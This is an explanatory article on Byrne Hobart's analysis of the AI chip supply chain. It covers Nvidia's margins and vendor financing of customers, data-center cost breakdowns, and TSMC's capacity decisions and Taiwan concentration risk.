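# Byrne Hobart on Nvidia, TSMC and the economics of the AI chip supply chain

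## Who Byrne Hobart is and how money moves through the AI chip supply chain

Byrne Hobart is a writer and investor who publishes The Diff, a newsletter about technology companies and the markets that fund them. One of his subjects is the AI hardware business, in which a chain of companies turns silicon wafers into the computing power behind products such as ChatGPT. Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, are in the middle of that chain.

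### Hobart and his newsletters

The Diff has more than 50,000 readers, according to its site. Hobart also writes Capital Gains, which explains financial ideas that "one's education may not have covered", according to the Complex Systems podcast page *Writing the first draft of financial history with Byrne Hobart*. Stripe Press published his book *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* in November 2024. His reputation as an analyst owes much to his warning about Silicon Valley Bank. RealClearBooks' *Bubbling Up* (2024) recounts that he wrote in February 2023 that the bank was "technically insolvent", shortly before depositors ran on it. Hobart used to work at a hedge fund. In The Browser's interview *Byrne Hobart On Finance And Culture*, he recalled musing about the oil market without reaching a conclusion, while a reader reached one and made money on it. He joked that this was perhaps why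 he had left the fund.

Much of Hobart's writing on chips is behind a paywall. In 2021 The Diff offered one free newsletter a week and three more posts to paying subscribers. The free pieces include The Diff's *IBM*, a 2021 history of an earlier dominant hardware maker, and Capital Gains' *Vendor Financing*, a September 2025 essay on Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI. *Vendor Financing* links to three subscriber-only Diff articles: one on companies that take shares in their customers, one on the debate over Nvidia, and one on Oracle's deal with OpenAI. It lists no holdings in the companies it discusses, so readers cannot tell whether Hobart has a financial stake in them.

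### From lithography machine to chatbot

Money moves through the supply chain in the opposite direction from chips. A user pays for an application, whose maker pays an AI lab, which pays a cloud company, which pays Nvidia, which pays the factories. Lenders and investors also put in a great deal of money, because the hardware must be paid for years before users have covered its cost.

The companies that equip chip factories are the furthest from the user in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML sells lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Its customers are factory owners such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. ASML's shipments are limited by how much it and a few specialist suppliers, such as the optics maker Zeiss, can build. The broker Interactive Brokers calls ASML and TSMC indispensable but places them on the lower-margin side of the business.

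TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other companies design. Its many customers include Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom, and factory capacity for the newest generations of chip limits its output. In *AI Value Capture* (2026), Nishball, Patel and Cheang of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected demand for one of these generations, N3, to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a chip factory costs so little compared with what buyers pay for AI hardware that Nvidia could subsidize entire new generations of them, so a lack of money does not explain the shortage of factories.

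An AI chip also needs memory, which comes from other manufacturers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They sell chip designers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data quickly, as well as ordinary memory, called DRAM, for the rest of the server. Factory capacity limits their output too. Nishball and colleagues reported in *AI Value Capture* that DRAM plants were already running above 90% of capacity in May 2026 and that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year.

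Nvidia is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. It sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that train and run most AI models, increasingly as part of complete racks that include networking and memory. How many it can sell depends on the wafers and memory it has secured from suppliers. Hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies, account for 60% of its data center revenue. MBI Deep Dives' *Survival of the Fastest* cites an analyst who says the true share may be nearer 80%, because hyperscalers also rent most of the GPUs that smaller clouds buy. Some hyperscalers reduce their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips, known as custom accelerators. Google, for example, designs its TPU with Broadcom.

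Cloud companies rent GPUs out by the hour. In mid-2026 a GPU from Nvidia's GB300 line cost about $4.00 an hour on a six-year contract and $6.75 on a one-year contract, according to Nishball, Cheang and Fong in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (2026). They write that the limit on cloud companies was data centers in 2025, chips by early 2026 and financing by the middle of the year. Financing is hardest to get for neoclouds, newer and smaller companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs. A lender will typically advance a neocloud 70–80% of a cluster's value, but only if a hyperscaler has promised to pay for the capacity, used or not, usually for five years. Without that promise even a leading neocloud pays about four percentage points more in interest. The hyperscalers are also borrowing. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued $108 billion of debt in 2025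 and another $194 billion by July 7, 2026, according to Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business*.

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic want more computing power than the cloud companies' other customers. They rent hardware for training (building a model from data) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests). They sell the results to people and businesses by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Their output depends on how much computing they can get.

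Applications such as coding assistants, legal research tools and customer service agents come last in the chain. Their makers buy tokens from the labs and sell a finished product, so a shortage further up the chain can affect them too. In early 2026, when it was short of computing capacity, Anthropic blocked outside programs such as OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, from using its subscriptions.

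One company can operate in several of these layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, builds data centers for its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### What one gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In October 2026 the research firm Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt site filled with Nvidia's newest racks, the Vera Rubin NVL72, costs $39.5 billion, according to *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (East Money).

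The estimate starts with the site's power supply. About 78% of the electricity reaches the AI racks, and cooling and other equipment use the rest. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 220 kilowatts, so the site can power 3,557 racks. They cost $26.8 billion at $7.52 million each. The table's site figures for hardware are Bernstein's prices per rack multiplied by 3,557, with small differences from rounding.

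| Item | Per rack ($ million) | Whole site ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, without their memory | 3.96 | 14.1 |
| Networking | 1.17 | 4.2 |
| DRAM | 0.89 | 3.2 |
| HBM | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| Flash storage | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| Other rack hardware | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| Land and buildings | – | 4.5 |
| Power equipment | – | 3.2 |
| Cooling outside the racks | – | 1.8 |
| Other mechanical and electrical systems | – | 3.2 |
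| **Total** | **7.52** | **39.5** |

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) use a higher total, $50 billion per gigawatt, in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*. Much of the gap may come from different ways of counting gigawatts. Bernstein divides the cost by all the electricity that enters the site. If it counted only the 78% that the AI racks draw, its estimate for the same site would be about $51 billion per gigawatt.

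Nvidia's share of the bill is less certain. It would receive about $14 billion for the GPUs alone, or nearly $27 billion if it sold everything in the racks. Figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an OpenAI site in Ohio imply $35–47 billion per gigawatt, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*. The two sources are closer when compared per GPU. Huang expects $150–200 billion from about 1.5 million GPUs, or $100,000 to $133,000 for each GPU and the equipment around it, and Bernstein's rack costs $104,000 per GPU. Huang's lower figure therefore fits Bernstein's prices if Nvidia supplies nearly the whole rack. His upper figure requires more expensive hardware.

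Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, and Bernstein assumes about 70% for Nvidia. A Rubin GPU sells for about $55,000, so at that margin it costs $16,500 to make and leaves $38,500, from which Nvidia pays its engineers, other overheads and taxes. The site holds about 256,000 GPUs, so Nvidia's gross profit on them is almost $10 billion, a quarter of everything the owner spends. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, put the margin at about 75%, which means a price four times the cost.

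The companies that make the parts get much less than Nvidia. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a similar breakdown that Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst, made a year earlier for an older Nvidia system. Nvidia's gross profit was about 29% of the cost of a $35 billion site, or roughly $10 billion. The foundry received about $1.1 billion in revenue for making the GPUs, before its own costs. Memory makers received 3–4%. Their position has improved since then, and in the 2026 table memory and storage come to about $6.4 billion, or 16% of the site. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one uses the prices that buyers pay, including a markup of about 10% that Bernstein expects Nvidia to add to HBM. But memory prices have also risen sixfold, which must account for some of the increase.

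A profit of $38,500 on a chip attracts competitors. Nvidia's moat, the lasting advantage that stops them from taking that profit, is partly CUDA, the software that most AI developers already write for. A rival can't overcome that advantage with a cheaper chip alone, as the cost of a gigawatt of capacity shows. Google's TPU costs about $22,000 without memory, well under half the price of a Rubin GPU, and Bernstein assumes that Broadcom earns a margin of only 55% on it. Yet a gigawatt of TPUs costs $39.0 billion, just $0.5 billion less than a gigawatt of Rubin, because each TPU system draws only about 80 kilowatts and filling the site takes 9,783 of them. The comparison holds electricity constant but leaves out how much computing each site delivers, which is what buyers care about most.

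The owner pays nearly all of the $39.5 billion before renting out any GPUs. Spending on assets that last for years is called capital expenditure. Accountants spread it over the life of the assets as depreciation, which comes to about $6.6 billion a year over six years. Electricity, even at a fairly high price, adds only $1.3 billion a year.

So the site's economics depend on how long the chips stay useful. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of the older GB200 systems costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. That rises to $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

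Hobart has written about an earlier version of this problem. In the 1960s IBM leased its computers to customers and depreciated them over five years. Independent leasing companies bought the same machines, assumed a ten-year life, undercut IBM's prices and still reported profits. In The Diff he called these companies "a bet against technology", because old computers would hold their value only if new ones did not improve too quickly. He sees a similar trade-off for GPUs. If AI models improve more slowly, he wrote in Capital Gains, Nvidia loses some of the demand that comes from ever larger training runs, but older chips may stay useful for longer because more of the work will be inference.

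### Where the profit might settle

Nvidia's quarter of the budget reflects one point in time, and informed people disagree about what comes next. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the labs to miss out on the gains because they buy from monopolists and sell to customers who can switch instantly. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball and colleagues argue that in 2026 the labs began to capture most of the value, after three years in which hardware and power suppliers took nearly all of it.

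Hobart asks which of these positions can last, and the telecom boom of the late 1990s is one of his reasons for doubt. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to build networks for a surge in data traffic. He points out that their demand forecasts were roughly right, but they built so much that the price of bandwidth fell close to zero, and YouTube and Netflix benefited. The telecom companies had no good way to charge more for valuable data than for other data. He thinks Nvidia faces a similar uncertainty, even though almost every AI company needs its chips. Nobody yet knows, in his words, "where value and durable competitive advantage will accrue".

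## Nvidia's margins, its moat and why it funds its customers

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier, while its revenue doubled to $115.8 billion. Hobart wrote in Capital Gains in September 2025 that the debate over Nvidia resembled the one in 2023, "just with bigger numbers".

Nvidia's profits have grown again since then, but investors now pay much less for each dollar of them. Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, but its value had dropped to $3.7 trillion by November 18, 2026, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Its price fell from about 39 times annual profit to about 14, taking annual profit as four times the latest quarter's at each date. Many investors evidently doubt that profits this high will last.

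### What protects the margin

Hobart attributes Nvidia's power mainly to scarcity. He compares the company with OPEC in the 1970s and with the suppliers of oil, rubber and winter coats in the Second World War. Those wartime suppliers had "enormous negotiating leverage" because some of the countries at war could not do without their goods. He finds few other parallels, because a single swing producer rarely faces an economy where one factor drives most of the change.

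A swing producer is a supplier that can raise or cut its output enough to move the market. Nvidia fits that description only loosely, because it depends on TSMC for wafers and can't raise output much at short notice. But it can decide which customers get chips first. Hobart's footnote on World War II gives an example of this kind of choice, in which the United States placed an oil embargo on Japan but used its leverage less aggressively with the Soviet Union. He doesn't discuss the risk that buyers will respond by looking for other suppliers. Japan went on to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, and a buyer that fears losing its supply of GPUs also has a reason to find another source.

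Hobart's essay does not cover software or networking, which other accounts treat as central to Nvidia's moat. In *Jensen Huang*, The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang attributes CUDA's strength to its programmability and the depth of its ecosystem. Developers can write new kinds of program for chips they already own and reuse a large stock of existing code. A company that switches to another chip has to rewrite some of that code and retrain its engineers.

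Networking matters because the GPUs in a training cluster work in step. One slow machine can stall all the others, as taekim's Substack article *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler* points out. Buyers therefore care about how well the whole system runs, and Nvidia sells the networking as well as the chips.

In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says Nvidia also earned better margins than AMD in their earlier competition over graphics cards, because it got better performance and power efficiency from a smaller chip. A smaller chip uses less of each wafer, so it costs less to make.

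Finally, Nvidia reserves supply far in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing. A rival with an equally good chip would still have to find factory capacity and memory that Nvidia had not already booked.

### Buyers that design their own chips

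Nvidia's largest customers have the most to gain from a cheaper chip. Gardizy called them "a looming problem" for the company in *Why Nvidia Aids Cloud Rivals of AWS, Google and Microsoft*. According to taekim, hyperscalers expect operating margins of 35–40% or more for themselves and would rather pay a custom-chip supplier a 25% margin than pay Nvidia 75%.

A chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100 at a 75% margin and for about $33 at a 25% margin. Huang disputes the lower figure, and MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser* quotes him as saying that margins on custom chips are "really quite high" too. Bernstein assumes a 55% margin for Broadcom, which implies a price of about $56 and would still save the buyer 44%. The buyer has to weigh that saving against the cost of designing the chip and writing software for it. A cheaper chip also may not make the whole data center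 much cheaper, as with Google's TPU.

A shortage protects Nvidia from some of this competition, because customers will take whatever chips they can get. MBI Deep Dives expects Google's TPU to hold up best if computing becomes relatively abundant. Search, YouTube, advertising and the Waymo robotaxis could keep TPUs busy even if no outside customer rented one. Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs would be more exposed.

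Hobart sees a threat to Nvidia from AI labs as well as cloud providers. He thinks Nvidia should fear the outcome where one lab wins and either dictates terms to its hardware suppliers or makes its own chips.

Nvidia's accounts do not yet show much damage from custom chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027. It expects a gross margin of 71–72%, according to secwatch.observer. Memory has become so expensive that it could by itself explain a three-point fall in the margin. Gross profit would still rise, from about $87 billion to about $93 billion. An extra week in the quarter inflates the revenue forecast, though. Over the usual thirteen weeks, revenue would grow 4% to about $121 billion, after growing 20% in the quarter before.

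### Hobart's case for funding customers

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to spend much of the money on Nvidia's GPUs. This is vendor financing, in which a seller lends to or invests in a customer, who uses the money to buy the seller's products. Hobart asks in the subtitle of his essay on the deal whether it is prudent, a Ponzi scheme, or both.

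Hobart starts with precedents that ended badly. In the late 1990s, Cisco lent telecom companies money to buy its networking equipment. Its revenue had grown by 36% a year for five years, and it had plenty of cash because it preferred to pay for acquisitions in shares. Cisco could also have argued that it knew better than a bank which of its customers would repay, but Hobart writes that this would have been wrong.

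His other example is Brunswick, which financed a boom in bowling alleys in the early 1960s that left many cities with mostly empty lanes. He is harder on Brunswick than on Cisco. He thinks the trusted supplier of a fashionable product should want patient customers with plenty of capital, because customers can so easily build too much and ruin the market.

Hobart then argues that Nvidia's case is different, first because it can absorb a loss. It had generated more than $70 billion of free cash flow over the previous four quarters, so losing the full $100 billion would wipe out about 17 months of free cash flow, which is painful but not fatal. He adds that this assumes OpenAI fails and "nothing else is affected".

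Nvidia also benefits from having many buyers, because each has less bargaining power in a market of ten than in a market of three. Hobart argues that Nvidia wants several viable operators of AI infrastructure, some renting GPUs out and others using them directly. That is why it makes sure that neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda get chips, and that there is always a lab, such as xAI, that needs huge amounts of capital.

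But Nvidia can't prevent one lab from winning. Hobart writes that its safest hedge is to pick that lab in advance, give it the resources to win and own part of it. If the lab wins, Nvidia would lose money as a supplier but make some back as a shareholder.

The hedge would probably recover only a small part of the loss. Suppose a dominant lab forced Nvidia's margin down from 75% to 65%. If the chips cost the same to make, prices would fall by 29%, costing Nvidia about $123 billion a year at the latest rate of data center sales. With a 10% stake, Nvidia would break even only if the lab's annual profit rose by $1.2 trillion. Keeping many buyers in business therefore seems to be worth more to Nvidia than owning part of the winner, though these figures are illustrative and not Hobart's.

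### Is Nvidia buying its own sales?

Hobart himself raises the objection that OpenAI may have taken Nvidia's money because nobody offered better terms than a supplier that wanted to raise its own revenue. If so, Nvidia's sales would overstate what its customers can afford. The deals also tie the companies' fortunes together. James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a slump in AI spending would cut both its chip sales and the value of its shares in customers.

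The objection is more serious if another buyer would have paid cash for the chips, as a simple example (again not Hobart's) shows. Nvidia invests $100 in a lab, and the lab spends it all on Nvidia's chips. At a 75% margin, the chips cost Nvidia about $25 to supply. Nvidia has paid out $125 and received $100, so it is down $25 in cash and owns shares that cost $100. It also reports $100 of revenue and $75 of gross profit. Suppose the lab then fails. If the chips would otherwise have gone unsold, Nvidia has lost $25. If someone else would have paid cash for them, Nvidia has also given up $75 of profit, so the deal has cost it $100.

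Vendor financing is expensive for Nvidia but adds little to its sales when chips are scarce. It mostly changes who gets the chips, which fits Hobart's view that Nvidia is shaping its market. When chips are plentiful, the financing is cheap and Nvidia's sales depend on it, as critics suspect.

The market has moved toward the second case. By the middle of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, the bottleneck had shifted from chips to financing, which implies that some buyers could get chips but not the money for them. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *How to Price a GPU Loan*, expect AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029. Nvidia says that some labs need more computing than their balance sheets and credit can support, 李 reports in *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户*. Because Nvidia helps such labs, some of its sales now depend on its own credit. That help does not prove that the demand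 is artificial, since a lab may have plenty of users and still be unable to borrow.

Hobart answers the objection by arguing that deals like this were inevitable. If a lab's competitors are growing fast, it has to match them or become irrelevant, so it takes money wherever it can find it. This argument explains well why labs accept the money, but it is a weaker defense of Nvidia, whose shareholders could lose a lot of money even if the deal was inevitable. Hobart also expects "a messy quarter or two" at some point, after which people will cite the OpenAI deal as a sign of how crazy the peak was.

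### From shares to guarantees

The $100 billion was a maximum, and Nvidia has since spread its money more widely. Osmonbekov reports that it spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly twelve times as much as in the same period a year earlier. These included AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. Nvidia's investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic look more like a bet on several possible winners than the single pick Hobart described.

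These purchases averaged about $19 billion a quarter. Even if all of that money had returned to Nvidia as orders, it would have paid for only a sixth of the company's latest quarterly sales. The indirect effect could be larger, because lenders often advance 70–80% of the value of a GPU cluster. A dollar from Nvidia that covers part of the rest can therefore support $3 to $5 of hardware.

Nvidia's largest commitment to OpenAI's expansion is now a guarantee. In July 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported talks about a campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion of financing for chips. Nvidia signed a smaller deal in August and capped its exposure at $105 billion. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) compares the guarantee to a car lease in which a third party promises that the car will be worth a set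 amount when the driver returns it.

The developer, SB Energy, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, failing that, try to sell the site. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall, up to the cap, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia. But OpenAI couldn't repay much if it were insolvent, and new tenants would be hard to find if it had failed because demand for AI computing had collapsed. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

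In return, Nvidia becomes the only supplier of AI chips for the first half of the campus. Hobart worries about a lab making its own hardware, and exclusivity addresses that more directly than a shareholding would, because OpenAI can't fill that half with chips of its own design. Nvidia expects about $600 billion of revenue by 2030 if OpenAI's use of its systems reaches roughly 16 gigawatts, 李 reports. OpenAI had already committed to about 12 of those gigawatts, so the Ohio deal would account for only part of that revenue.

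### More buyers, or the same ones at one remove

Nvidia supports neoclouds in a similar way. In September 2025 it agreed to buy unsold computing capacity from CoreWeave through April 2032, under a $6.3 billion contract, according to *The Economics of Idle GPUs*. This promise gives lenders some assurance that the GPUs will earn money. TechSpot counts six financing platforms linked to Nvidia, including a $100 billion vehicle with the investment firm Brookfield in 2025. By October 2026 Nvidia's future commitments to neoclouds came to $32 billion.

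Nvidia's sales suggest that the strategy is working. The latest figures and growth rates in the table come from secwatch.observer. The year-earlier figures and the hyperscalers' growth rate are calculated from them.

| Data center customers | Quarter to October 2025 ($ billion) | Quarter to October 2026 ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 35.1 | 60.1 | 71% |
| AI clouds, industry and other businesses | 16.1 | 47.5 | 195% |
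| Total | 51.2 | 107.6 | 110% |

The hyperscalers' share fell from about 69% to 56% in a year, as one would expect from Hobart's argument. But the figures count chips by buyer, not by user, and hyperscalers rent much of the neoclouds' capacity. Where's Your Ed At's *Is There Any Real Money In Renting Out AI GPUs?*, a critical account of the business, found that CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius had little real revenue outside Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia itself. If those few customers stopped renting, many of Nvidia's new buyers would be in trouble at the same time.

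Hobart's condition leaves out this situation. Nine months of share purchases, the maximum payout on all of Nvidia's guarantees ($118 billion) and its commitments to neoclouds total about $208 billion. If Nvidia lost all of it, it could earn the money back in under ten months at its latest quarterly profit of $65.3 billion, so its exposure is smaller relative to its earnings than the OpenAI plan was in 2025. But a slump that wiped out those commitments would also reduce profit. If profit fell to its level of a year earlier, recovering the same loss would take about 20 months.

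Nvidia would also have $390 billion of supply commitments. Its cost of sales was about $29 billion in the latest quarter, so the commitments equal more than three years of such costs. It could probably delay or renegotiate some of them, but they are still a bigger danger in a slump than the OpenAI investment that worried people in 2025. Hobart's claim that Nvidia would survive the loss of OpenAI still looks right, but other losses would probably accompany it.

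### Nvidia after Huang

Huang, who built this network of deals, resigned as chief executive and left the board on November 12, 2026, after 33 years. He left after what Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, calls a two-week "spy and affairs scandal". Nvidia made Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, interim chief executive while the board looks for a successor.

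CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies* (2026) reports that Wall Street analysts expect Huang's resignation to hurt Nvidia, partly because of his deep relationships in the industry. Those relationships matter more in a business that chooses which customers to finance than in one that sells to anyone at a list price. However, Hobart's case for the financing deals is based on Nvidia's market position, which Huang's resignation did not change. Hyperscalers still design their own chips, and labs still need more money than they can easily borrow.

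Kress has kept the policy so far. On November 17 she told analysts that Nvidia would help suppliers that need capital and would finance selected customers' data centers, although judging which ones are suitable takes "a lot of work". Kisner expects her to continue Huang's approach with slightly more caution.

Kress intends to use the remaining $227.3 billion of Nvidia's buyback authorization by the end of fiscal 2028, which is about $45 billion a quarter. Dividends take another $6 billion. At the latest rate of profit, that leaves about $14 billion a quarter, less than the $19 billion Nvidia has been spending on other companies' shares. Unless profits keep growing, Nvidia will have to slow its buybacks or its investments, or draw on its reserves.

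## TSMC's position and the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan

Huang's successor will still depend on TSMC, which makes Nvidia's GPUs mostly in Taiwan. In early December 2020, Hobart wrote one piece on TSMC's business and another, The Diff's *Taiwan and Supply Chain Frenmity*, on why the company developed in Taiwan and what that means. In late 2022, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Byrne Hobart* how to bet on AI while hedging against an invasion of Taiwan. Neither the Taiwan essay nor his answer to Patel covers American chip subsidies or export controls. Hobart expects more countries to come to see control of their hardware, software and energy as critical.

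### How chipmaking came to Taiwan

Hobart traces TSMC to the way Taiwan industrialized. Japan and South Korea steered bank loans to large companies in heavy industry, while Taiwan had many tiny companies making goods for foreign brands. These companies started with cheap labor; in the mid-1960s a Taiwanese textile worker earned $23 a month, against $69 in Japan and $333 in the United States. When Taiwanese wages rose, the companies moved their factories to China. Taiwan's share of American shoe imports fell from 30% in 1987 to 3% in 1992, but the suppliers mostly stayed the same.

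TSMC began as a joint venture with the government, which was unusual for a Taiwanese exporter, but like other exporters it was willing to work for any brand. A foundry also suited Taiwan, which by then had large savings and no advantage in cheap labor. By 2020 TSMC had over half of the foundry market, three times the share of its nearest competitor. More than 90% of its capacity and 87% of its employees are in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*.

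### The cost of building too much or too little

Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital expenditure, as Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, explains in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026). If demand falls, the depreciation continues. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and lasts five years, so depreciation is $4 billion a year. When full, it earns $8 billion in revenue and spends $1 billion on materials and other running costs, which leaves a profit of $3 billion. At half capacity, revenue falls to $4 billion and running costs to $0.5 billion, and the factory loses $0.5 billion a year. (These figures are invented, but the proportions show why a foundry fears empty factories.)

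If TSMC builds too little capacity, it misses out on only some extra profit, but its customers lose far more. Rasgon's 2025 breakdown of a data center implies that each dollar of wafers TSMC doesn't make can cost Nvidia about $9 of gross profit, not counting losses to cloud companies and labs.

TSMC has used some of its bargaining power. In 2021 it stopped cutting prices, which was effectively an increase in an industry where computing power has always become cheaper, according to *HOW TSMC HAS MASTERED CHIPMAKING*. It has since raised prices. Judging by Rasgon's figures, it could charge much more, because doubling the foundry's price would have added only about 3% to the cost of the site if Nvidia had passed on just the increase. StationLM's *A Call to Action for TSMC’s AI Customers, Wall Street’s Netflix Anxiety* (2026), a summary of Thompson's podcast, attributes the restraint to TSMC's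 "foundry-first culture". Restraint also makes commercial sense, because TSMC needs full factories for many years and very high prices would encourage customers to try Samsung or Intel.

### Capital expenditure and the shortage

TSMC raised its capital expenditure from $17 billion in 2020 to $30 billion in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage. In January 2022 it planned to spend $40–44 billion that year, according to Stratechery's *The Intel Split*. ChatGPT came out that November and set off a huge increase in spending by hyperscalers, but TSMC cut its own spending in both 2023 and 2024, bringing it back to about $30 billion.

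TSMC's capital spending rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and the company planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. Even the top of that range is less than Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". He had spent months questioning his customers and their customers. Cloud companies told him they had arranged their power supply years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

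A factory takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected spending in 2026 to add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029.

TSMC became somewhat more willing to expand during the year. By April it expected to spend near the top of its range and was adding factories for N3 chips in Tainan, Arizona and Japan, according to Raydata's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026), a set of notes on a later Thompson article. This was unusual because N3 was already past its planned expansion. The Arizona factory should reach volume production in the second half of 2027 and the Japanese one in 2028. TSMC is also expanding N2, its newest generation, faster than it expanded N3. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts N2 capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the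 end of 2026, though some estimates reach 140,000.

The shortage has continued anyway. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Nvidia Climbing the Wall of Worries*, Nvidia forecast in August 2026 that its revenue would grow about 70% in its next fiscal year, to nearly $700 billion, and said it could probably double its revenue without supply limits. TSMC isn't responsible for all of the roughly $120 billion difference, because memory is also in short supply.

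### Thompson's case for a second supplier

Thompson calls TSMC the brake on the AI buildout. He considers its caution rational but says it has passed the risk to the hyperscalers, who lose revenue that never shows up in their accounts. Building more would mean taking that risk back, which Thompson thinks TSMC has already declined to do. He thinks only competition from Samsung or Intel would persuade it to build more. TSMC would invest more if it feared losing customers, and the rival's factories would also add capacity.

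TSMC's customers have good reasons to stay, however, because getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years, and a failed product costs far more than cheaper wafers could save. Tesla has nevertheless chosen Samsung for future chips, and Stratechery expects that choice to establish Samsung as the industry's second supplier.

Besides competition, long-term purchase guarantees from large customers might also encourage TSMC to build more factories. TSMC can afford to build them, but it has no assurance that they will still be full years later. Nvidia's large supply commitments suggest that it already accepts some of this risk.

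Hobart's available comments on TSMC predate the AI shortage and are more about losing existing factories than failing to build new ones. In 2022 he called Intel and TSMC "sort of America's last hopes" if Taiwan fell. Thompson also wants a stronger Intel, but he doubts that fear of war will persuade companies to fund one, because they rarely buy insurance against a disaster that may never happen. He thinks lost sales are more likely to persuade them, and that production outside Taiwan would then grow as a side effect.

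Thompson is willing to risk overbuilding in a bubble for the potential benefits. The telecom boom that Hobart describes only partly supports his view, because the gains went to later internet companies rather than the network builders. Wei would be in the builders' position if AI demand fell short.

### Invasion, blockade, pressure and export limits

An invasion would do the most damage, but Thompson notes that Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC's factories without one. Either could stop more than 90% of the company's production for years, and some of it might never return. Replacing many factories at once would take much longer than the two to three years needed for one, because ASML can build only a limited number of lithography machines and most of TSMC's engineers live in Taiwan. Hobart imagined the United States moving the best engineers to Arizona as an invasion became more likely,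 and compared this to Operation Paperclip, which brought German scientists to America after the Second World War. He said TSMC would survive in that case, but without some valuable assets.

Factories elsewhere could replace only a small part of the loss. Borecraft estimates that Intel's most advanced line can produce at most around 40,000 wafers a month, less than half of TSMC's expected N2 capacity. As of April 2024, Intel itself outsourced roughly 30% of its silicon and relied on TSMC for its most complex chips, according to American Affairs. The American government has tried to change this through the CHIPS Act of 2022, which offered $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a 25% tax credit, as Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS* recounts. TSMC's Arizona plant makes advanced chips, but as of January 2026 they had to go back to Taiwan for testing and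 for packaging, the step that turns bare silicon into a usable part.

A blockade would therefore hold up Arizona's chips as well as Taiwan's. Taiwan's factories would survive but could not export chips or import materials, and the island imports nearly all of its fuel. Hobart mentions that after the Chinese Civil War the government encouraged farming partly so that the island could feed itself in a blockade, but chip factories can't become self-sufficient in that way. Production would probably stop for most of the blockade and, assuming no damage, take some months to recover afterward.

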